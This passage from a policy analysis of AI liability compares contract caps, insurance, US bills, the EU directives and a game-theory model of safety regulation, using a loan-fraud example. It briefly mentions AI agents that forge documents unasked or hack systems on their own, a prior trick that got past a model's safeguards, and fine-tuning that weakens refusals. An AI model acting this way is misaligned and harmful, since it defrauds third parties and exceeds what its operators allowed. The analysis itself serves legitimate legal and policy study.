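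The framework is more useful for misapplication than for misuse. If an agent forges a payslip that an honest applicant never asked for, the court could see this in the log, and most of the fault would fall on the developer or the software firm. But a ring that asks for false applications and gets them is using the model as a tool, and under the framework the court would return to ordinary law. The framework also offers little guidance on how the developer and the software firm should share whatever does not fall on the user.

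### What API contracts change

Companies can agree in advance how to share losses among themselves. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap each side's liability at the "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". They also rule out claims for lost profits and other indirect losses. The cap applies to negligence and strict product liability as well as to breach of contract. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and disclaims any promise that the output is accurate or fit for a particular purpose.

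The terms also contain indemnities, which are promises to pay the other side's losses or legal costs. Customers must defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to inputs from their users or to use that breaks its usage policy, and must pay any resulting judgment. Because almost every request contains an input, the customers' indemnity could cover a great many claims. Anthropic indemnifies customers only against claims that authorised use of its services infringed someone's intellectual property. The cap does not limit either indemnity.

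OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, likewise describe an indemnity for API customers whose output infringes intellectual property. Customers lose the indemnity if they or their end users disabled or ignored relevant safety features. For users of OpenAI's agents, the terms state, "You are responsible for actions they take". OpenAI also limits what a business customer can recover to the past twelve months' payments, according to an automated summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. The same site quotes exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

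Suppose the software firm in the loan case accepted terms like Anthropic's and paid the developer $500,000 in fees last year. If lenders sue the firm over the $30 million fraud, the firm can recover at most $500,000 from the developer. With identity checks in place, that exposure costs the developer an average of $25,000 a year, too little to justify buying a $400,000 filter. If the lenders sue the developer instead, the developer can demand that the firm reimburse it. The contract therefore shifts almost the whole loss to the firm, which has the least money.

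Courts do not enforce all such terms. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with US customers, and it does not let a company exempt itself from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. Anthropic's indemnities exclude claims to the extent they arise from the protected party's own fraud, wilful misconduct or violation of law, but do not mention negligence. California courts have often declined to read a general indemnity as covering a company's own active negligence, so a developer that left thousands of fraud flags unread might have to bear that part of the loss. A large bank may also be able to negotiate a higher cap.

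Anthropic's terms bind only Anthropic and its customer. A person the ring impersonated can therefore sue the developer in open court, rather than in the arbitration required of customers, for the full amount that tort law allows. The indemnity matters only afterwards, when the developer asks the software firm to reimburse it, and the developer bears the loss if the firm is bankrupt.

A lender has no contract with the developer, but its contract with the software firm may limit claims against the firm's suppliers. Some bills would void such waivers (see "Decide whether a statute should fix the division").

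### What insurance covers

An indemnity from a small firm is worth much more if an insurer backs it. Insurance can also restore the firm's reason to check identities. If the firm had to answer for the whole $30 million and an insurer covered it, the insurer would expect to pay $1.8 million a year without the checks and $0.9 million with them. If the premium reflected this difference, the firm would save well over the $0.3 million it spent on the checks, provided the insurer could verify that the firm did them. Yao similarly suggests lower premiums for agents that keep proper logs and ask before high-risk steps.

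Ordinary business insurance may not cover all losses from misuse. General liability policies mainly cover bodily injury and property damage, so they might pay for harm to a patient from a medical app but usually not for losses from loan fraud. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to add standard clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. These clauses are optional, so two software firms with otherwise similar policies may have very different cover. Technology companies often buy separate "errors and omissions" insurance for customers' financial losses, but some insurers restrict AI claims under those policies too.

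Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began backing a policy from the start-up Armilla that pays legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, introduced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. A policy that covers only poor performance might not help in the loan case, because the assistant was working as intended.

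A developer that relies on a customer's indemnity should therefore read the customer's policy, including its exclusions, and compare its limit with the harm the product could do. A $1 million policy would cover about 3 per cent of the $30 million fraud.

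## Decide whether a statute should fix the division

Contracts and insurance may leave victims of the loan fraud unpaid, and courts in different states will divide the fault differently. A legislature could fix the division in advance, but the US Congress had not done so by early December 2026. In August, the law firm Steptoe's (2026) tracker of selected federal AI bills listed only one enacted statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

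A statute could give developers immunity in return for disclosing enough about their models, as Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in the *RISE Act of 2025*, a bill before the U.S. Congress. It could shield them from liability for other people's crimes, as the White House (2026) recommended in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. Or it could treat them like manufacturers. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), another bill before Congress, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, takes that approach. So does the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The EU combines product liability with direct regulation of model developers.

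| Design | Whom it protects | What the developer must disclose | What misuse does to the developer's liability | What victims can recover from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity for disclosure | Developers whose product a licensed professional uses for a client | Tests, instructions to the model, known failures | Ordinary law still applies to crimes by outsiders | Nothing for covered errors, unless the developer was reckless or worse |
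| Shield against others' crimes | Developers, under state law | Nothing about the model | Ends it, on a broad reading | Nothing for a user's crime, on that reading |
| Product liability, federal bill | Firms that use a model unmodified, if the developer can pay | Adequate warnings and instructions | Foreseeable misuse does not end it | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm |
| Product liability, model state bill | Customers, against contracts that shift the developer's liability to them | Adequate warnings; test records if someone sues | Weak safeguards count as evidence of a defect | Whatever the state's product law allows |
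| EU law | Injured individuals, against contractual waivers | Documentation for downstream firms | No reduction if the product was defective | Injury and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss |

### Immunity in return for disclosure

The RISE Act would extend the idea behind the learned intermediary rule, under which a drug maker can meet its duty by warning the doctor. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors its product makes when a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client. Such a professional must have specialised training and a licence, owe clients a duty of care, and exercise independent judgment in using the tool. A doctor who reads a model's summary of a patient's record would qualify, but neither founder of the medicines app would.

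To earn the immunity, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before release and keep both up to date. The model card describes the training data, tests, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards, at least as rigorously as the developer's peers do. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including the system prompt, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance for people who rate the model's answers. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each omission in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, how it fails and which tasks it suits.

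These conditions are harder to apply when a developer sells through an API. The bill's definition of "developer" includes any business that sells an AI product under its own brand, so a software firm could earn immunity too. But the firm writes the system prompt and may not want competitors to read it. The bill leaves open whether the foundation model developer loses its immunity if the firm refuses to publish it.

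The developer has 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. Suppose it learns on 1 March that its model omits drug allergies that appear only in scanned letters, and it tells nobody. A patient harmed on 10 April can defeat the immunity by pointing to the missing update, if the update would have led the doctor to check the letter, but a patient harmed on 20 March cannot, because the deadline had not yet passed. That deadline is long, given that the developer could email every hospital in an afternoon.

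The bill's immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, or state-law claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use. But it would bar a claim that the developer carelessly left out a cheap safeguard, if the developer had disclosed the weakness. A warning alone would not defeat that claim under ordinary design law, so the bill would give disclosure much more legal effect than a warning has now. The patient could still sue the doctor, but the doctor can't repair the model.

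The bill at least gives developers a reason to publish what they know. It gives them less reason to look for further limitations, since the documentation for professionals covers only known ones. Comparing each model card with those of industry peers helps only if the peers test thoroughly.

The bill does not cover the fraud ring because the ring has no licence and no client. The bill's definition of an error includes "fabricated" output that could foreseeably cause harm, which might literally describe a forged payslip, but its limit to professional use excludes the ring's crimes. The limit makes sense because a professional can catch a model's mistake before it reaches the client, and owes the client compensation for carelessness. Nobody plays that role between a criminal and his victim. A dishonest accountant who forged payslips for clients would be a harder case, but a court could treat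 the forgery as outside professional use.

According to PYMNTS, Lummis says her bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" because it requires disclosure and leaves professionals responsible for their advice. The bill has made little progress since June 2025. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists it as still in the Senate's commerce committee, and its planned effective date, 1 December 2025, has passed. Like every bill in this Congress, it lapses in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

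### A shield against liability for other people's crimes

The White House published its framework on 20 March 2026 as advice to Congress, which would have to turn it into law. Among other limits on the states, it recommends that they not "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Developers would not have to publish tests or give warnings to receive this protection.

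The shield's effect depends on what "penalize" means. The framework also says that states should keep enforcing generally applicable laws against developers, including fraud and consumer protection laws. Negligence law is also generally applicable. If the shield blocks only fines and statutes aimed at AI, the people whose names the fraud ring used could still sue the developer. If it also blocks awards of damages, they could not, even if the developer had ignored thousands of fraud flags.

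Lawyers disagree about how much the framework would protect developers. The law firm Proskauer thinks it would keep model makers from being liable for their users' bad acts, but would stop short of full immunity because it preserves general state laws. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* reads it more broadly, as overriding for AI the states' long-standing principle that manufacturers are accountable for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely. The article adds that preserving general laws may not help victims much, because developers argue in court that those laws do not fit chatbots.

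Supporters can argue that a toolmaker should not answer for other people's crimes, and that fifty different state rules would make general-purpose models harder to sell. The White House regards AI development as inherently interstate. Just Security accepts that it crosses state lines, but argues that Congress should therefore regulate developers rather than leave them unregulated.

Even if everyone agreed on the aim, courts would have trouble separating a developer's own wrongdoing from its users'. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, cites a California law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users in crisis. A company without them has broken its own duty, whatever its users do. She expects such specific laws to survive, but thinks a broad duty to monitor users and adapt safeguards would be easier to attack as a penalty for users'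 conduct. States might then write only narrow laws. The same difficulty arises in the Tumbler Ridge suits, where the families blame OpenAI for its own decision not to call the police, but the company could answer that they want to make it pay for someone else's shooting.

Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the potential shield to the defences that protect gun manufacturers, which Congress created in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. In *Mullenix on Industrywide Legislative Liability Immunity* (2026), an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, University of Texas law professor Linda Mullenix writes that the statute has effectively immunised the whole gun industry. She also points to an April 2026 bill that would use the statute as a model for protecting energy companies from climate lawsuits.

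But the gun statute has exceptions. A victim can still sue a shop that supplies a gun to someone it has reason to think is dangerous, as Janet Delana did in Missouri. A victim can also sue a company that knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns, which allowed part of the Sandy Hook families' case to proceed. The White House's single sentence has no such exceptions. If Congress enacted it as written and courts read it broadly, a developer that kept serving a scam operator after a police warning could have more protection than a gun shop.

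The administration has since sounded less protective of developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that creators "are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The two positions could be compatible if developers were liable for what their agents do unprompted but not for what criminals do with them. The fraud ring's victims would then have no claim against the developer.

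Not all Republicans in Congress have followed the framework either. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, released two days before the framework, would impose a duty on developers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Alston & Bird, another law firm, lists developer liability among the draft's notable differences from the framework.

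A House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a text that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

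### Treating the developer as a manufacturer

The AI LEAD Act would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about its product. The developer would also be strictly liable for a product that is unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". A usage policy that bans fraud would not end this liability, because loan fraud is easy to foresee. The victim would still have to prove that the model was defective, which is difficult if it only wrote persuasive letters.

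The bill defines harm to include financial and reputational injury, which ordinary negligence law often leaves out. A person whose name the ring used could claim for damage to her credit record without showing physical harm. The lenders might not benefit, because although one section heading refers to liability for harm to a "business or consumer", the section on who may sue lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals.

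Anyone who uses or operates a model counts as a "deployer", including both the software firm and the fraud ring. A deployer is liable like a developer if it substantially modifies the model or deliberately misuses it. If it did neither, the court must dismiss it from the case on request, so long as the developer is in court and can pay. A software firm that let one person apply under forty names might therefore escape this federal claim, although a victim could still sue it under state law. If state courts did not hold the firm liable, it would have little reason to check identities, even though identity checks prevented more fraud than the developer's filter in the earlier example.

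The bill is harsher on deployers when the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, because a deployer may then have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. The two founders of the medicines app could face ruin for choosing a foreign model with a hidden defect, and their right to recover the money from its developer would be worth little.

The Future of Life Institute wrote its model bill to supplement each state's existing product liability law. Under the bill, a frontier AI model would be a product even if people could use it only through an API, and its developer would be treated as the manufacturer. To avoid that status, the developer would have to prove that someone else altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning and prompt writing would not count as such alterations.

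Deliberate misuse would become part of the test for a defect. Courts would consider whether the developer's safeguards were reasonably robust against foreseeable tricks, and whether it monitored use and controlled access. The film-prop trick from June would be strong evidence against a developer. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years, which would conflict with zero-retention contracts. As in Yao's framework, a judge could hold missing records against them.

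The Institute's own summary makes the bill sound narrower than it is. Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) tells start-ups that only frontier developers are liable, and associates those developers with training runs above 10²⁶ calculations. But the bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, with no minimum amount of computing. It also makes distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable for a defective model if their own conduct helped cause the harm. The app's founders could therefore owe a victim the whole award and have to seek the developer's share afterwards.

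The model bill does not widen the kinds of loss that victims can recover, so in most states the lenders would still face the usual bar on purely financial claims. The bill would also treat a model's outputs as part of the product, whereas in *Garcia* Judge Conway excluded claims that arose from ideas and expressions. When the harmful output was ordinary text, developers would challenge that provision under the First Amendment, which a state statute cannot override. A separate model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, because victims cannot easily prove fault when the developers hold the evidence.

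Both product liability bills restrict contracts that shift liability downstream. The AI LEAD Act would make unenforceable any term in a developer's contract that waives rights or "unreasonably limits liability". The software firm could use this to challenge the cap that limited its recovery to $500,000 in the loan case. It is less clear that the firm could escape its own promise to indemnify the developer. The developer would argue that it remains liable to victims and that the indemnity only settles who ultimately pays.

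The Future of Life Institute's bill removes that argument by voiding any promise to indemnify, defend or hold harmless a frontier developer for liability under the bill. The developer's promises to protect its customers remain valid. This suits a small firm that had to accept standard terms and cannot test or repair the model. It makes less sense for a large bank that wants to accept more risk for a lower price, particularly when its own fraud team can best control that risk. A legislature could let large customers agree to indemnities as long as victims can still collect from the developer.

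No state has to adopt the model bill, and the AI LEAD Act has the same January deadline as the RISE Act. In autumn 2026, Congress turned to AI agents that hack systems by themselves. Hawley said he would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). At the same hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged strict liability for developers. Hawley then introduced a bill with Senator Chris Murphy that covers civil and criminal liability for hacking (Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). As Stanciuc describes the bill, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. That would be much easier to prove than recklessness.

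Trahan released her own draft, the CLAIM Act, in October to make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents (Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. A statute about agents acting on their own would help someone if an agent attacked their computer unprompted, but probably not someone harmed by a ring that told the model what to write.

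### The EU's combination

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states had until that date to write it into national law. The directive treats software, including online software, as a product, so the American dispute over whether a chatbot is a service matters much less. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, though a substantial later modification can bring one under the new rules.

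If a defective component makes a finished product defective, the company that made the component is liable alongside the product's manufacturer. A foundation model inside a medical app can be such a component. The model's developer has a defence if the fault lay in the app's design or in instructions the app's maker gave the developer. The victim can collect the whole loss from either company, and neither can limit by contract what it owes her.

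Someone else's wrongdoing does not reduce the developer's liability when a defect also contributed to the harm. The directive's preamble gives the example of an attacker exploiting a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. But the victim must first show that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a child's mistake. It is uncertain whether deliberately forging documents could ever fit that description. A model that forges a payslip despite its developer's promise to block such requests seems easier to call defective than one that writes good letters.

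Instructions and warnings help determine what safety people can expect, but under the preamble a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe. A developer that supplied a hospital with a dangerous summarising tool could not avoid liability by listing everything the tool might omit. Patients would also have help proving their claims, because courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The presumption based on obvious malfunction resembles the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan wants in US negligence law.

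The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data, except data used even partly for work. Only individuals can claim, and purely financial loss does not qualify, so the lenders and most of the people whose names the ring used would have to rely on national tort law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

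The AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone is hurt. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to give firms that build on those models enough information to understand what they can and cannot do. A software firm therefore has a legal right to documentation, whereas in the United States it must rely on its contract. Unlike the RISE Act's model card, this documentation does not have to be public, so it could include details that a fraud ring could exploit if they were published.

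Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has it. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since August 2026, but the fines do not go to victims. Like SR 26-2, the American bank guidance, the Act gives victims no right to damages. A breach could still help a claimant, because the Product Liability Directive presumes a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm the claimant suffered. Courts have yet to decide whether Article 55 counts as such a rule.

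### How a weak rule for downstream firms can backfire

A legislature might prefer to leave developers alone and regulate the firms that build products on their models, since those firms know what the products are for. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show how this could make products less safe. Their players are a regulator, a company that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, here the developer and the software firm. They move in this order:

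1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the firm or both.
2. The developer and the firm agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer decides how much safety to build into the model.
4. The firm adds more safety, or none, and the product goes on sale.

If either company walks away, both earn nothing. In the simplest version, revenue rises steadily with the safety of the finished product, but each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. Let *d* be the safety the developer builds in and *s* the safety of the finished product. If the companies split the revenue equally, and the revenue rate and both cost rates equal 1, the developer earns *s*/2 − *d*² and the firm earns *s*/2 − (*s* − *d*)².

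With no rule, each company adds 0.25, the point at which one more unit of safety would cost it as much as it brought in. Now suppose the regulator requires the firm to sell a product with safety of at least 0.4. This looks harmless, because the product already reaches 0.5. But the developer now knows that the firm must get to 0.4 even if the model arrives with no safety at all. The developer builds in none, saves the cost and still collects half the revenue:

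| Rule | Developer builds in | Finished product | Developer earns | Firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Firm must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Firm must reach 0.6 | About 0.05 | 0.6 | About 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and firm must reach 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the firm makes the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a range exists for every fixed split that gives both companies a share of the revenue. A minimum of 0.6 raises safety, but the firm does nearly all the work and is left with no profit.

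The last row shows why companies might want regulation. Both earn more than they would without a rule, and the product is twice as safe. They could not have reached this result by agreement, because the firm would gain by cutting its own effort once the developer had paid for a safer model. Setting minimums for both companies prevents this.

The rule backfires only if buyers pay more for safety, because otherwise the developer would build none in even without a rule. The firm must also be able to replace whatever safety the developer leaves out, since the economic model treats safety as one quantity that either company can supply. A firm using an API can add identity checks, but it cannot retrain the foundation model to refuse forged payslips. A firm that could not meet the minimum by itself would leave the market, and the developer would lose its share of the revenue, so the developer would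 have a reason to keep its safeguards.

The effect also depends on the firm obeying the rule and the developer expecting it to. In the simplest version, the developer has only one customer. A real developer sells the same model to thousands of businesses and would be unlikely to drop a safeguard for all of them because lenders' software firms faced a new rule. The effect can still occur with more customers, as in an example with three specialists where a safety minimum that applied only to the specialists reduced safety for two of them.

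The researchers did not test the theory against how developers have behaved, and their game has no victims, lawsuits or criminals. The theory is still a reason to be careful with any statute that leaves safety work to downstream firms. The RISE Act carries some of this risk, because professionals would have to catch errors while an immune developer had less reason to avoid them. Its disclosure rules might limit the damage if professionals used them to choose safer products. The AI LEAD Act has almost the opposite problem, since it puts most of the liability on the developer and may give a careless software firm too little reason to act.

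### Rules for firms that modify models

Williams and colleagues compare three policy options for firms that modify someone else's model by fine-tuning it or connecting it to other software. Governments could regulate those firms directly, for example by requiring them to test for dangerous new abilities and report incidents. They could make the original developer limit what others can change. Or they could pass no new regulation and instead clarify how tort law applies to such firms or publish voluntary guidance.

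Each option has a weakness. Firms that modify models are numerous, spread around the world and often small, and they may know too little about the original model to find the risks their changes create. The developer knows the model better but cannot predict every change its customers will make. Guidance places little burden on firms, but a firm can ignore it if removing a safeguard is profitable.

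Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance for everyone and have any government rules for developers cover risks from modification. They would add duties for firms that modify models only where those firms can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Laufer and colleagues' game supports starting with the developer, but it gives a stronger reason to regulate both the developer and the modifying firm, because the product was safest when both had to meet minimum safety standards. The game leaves out the cost of inspecting thousands of small firms, which is one of the main reasons Williams and colleagues hesitate to regulate them.

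The EU has mostly followed the cautious course. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few firms will reach that threshold. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, since a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. A software firm that trained the loan assistant on a few hundred examples of readily complying with requests could make it much more willing to forge payslips while staying far below the threshold.

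A legislature could instead base the duty on what the firm changes and what the product does. A firm that fine-tunes a model for lending or medicine could have to repeat the developer's misuse tests on its own version and send the developer the results. A firm that only writes instructions for the model in a recipe app would not have to file anything. The developer would have to supply the tests, which takes little extra work once it has written them, and could switch off fine-tuning for a firm that never sent results.
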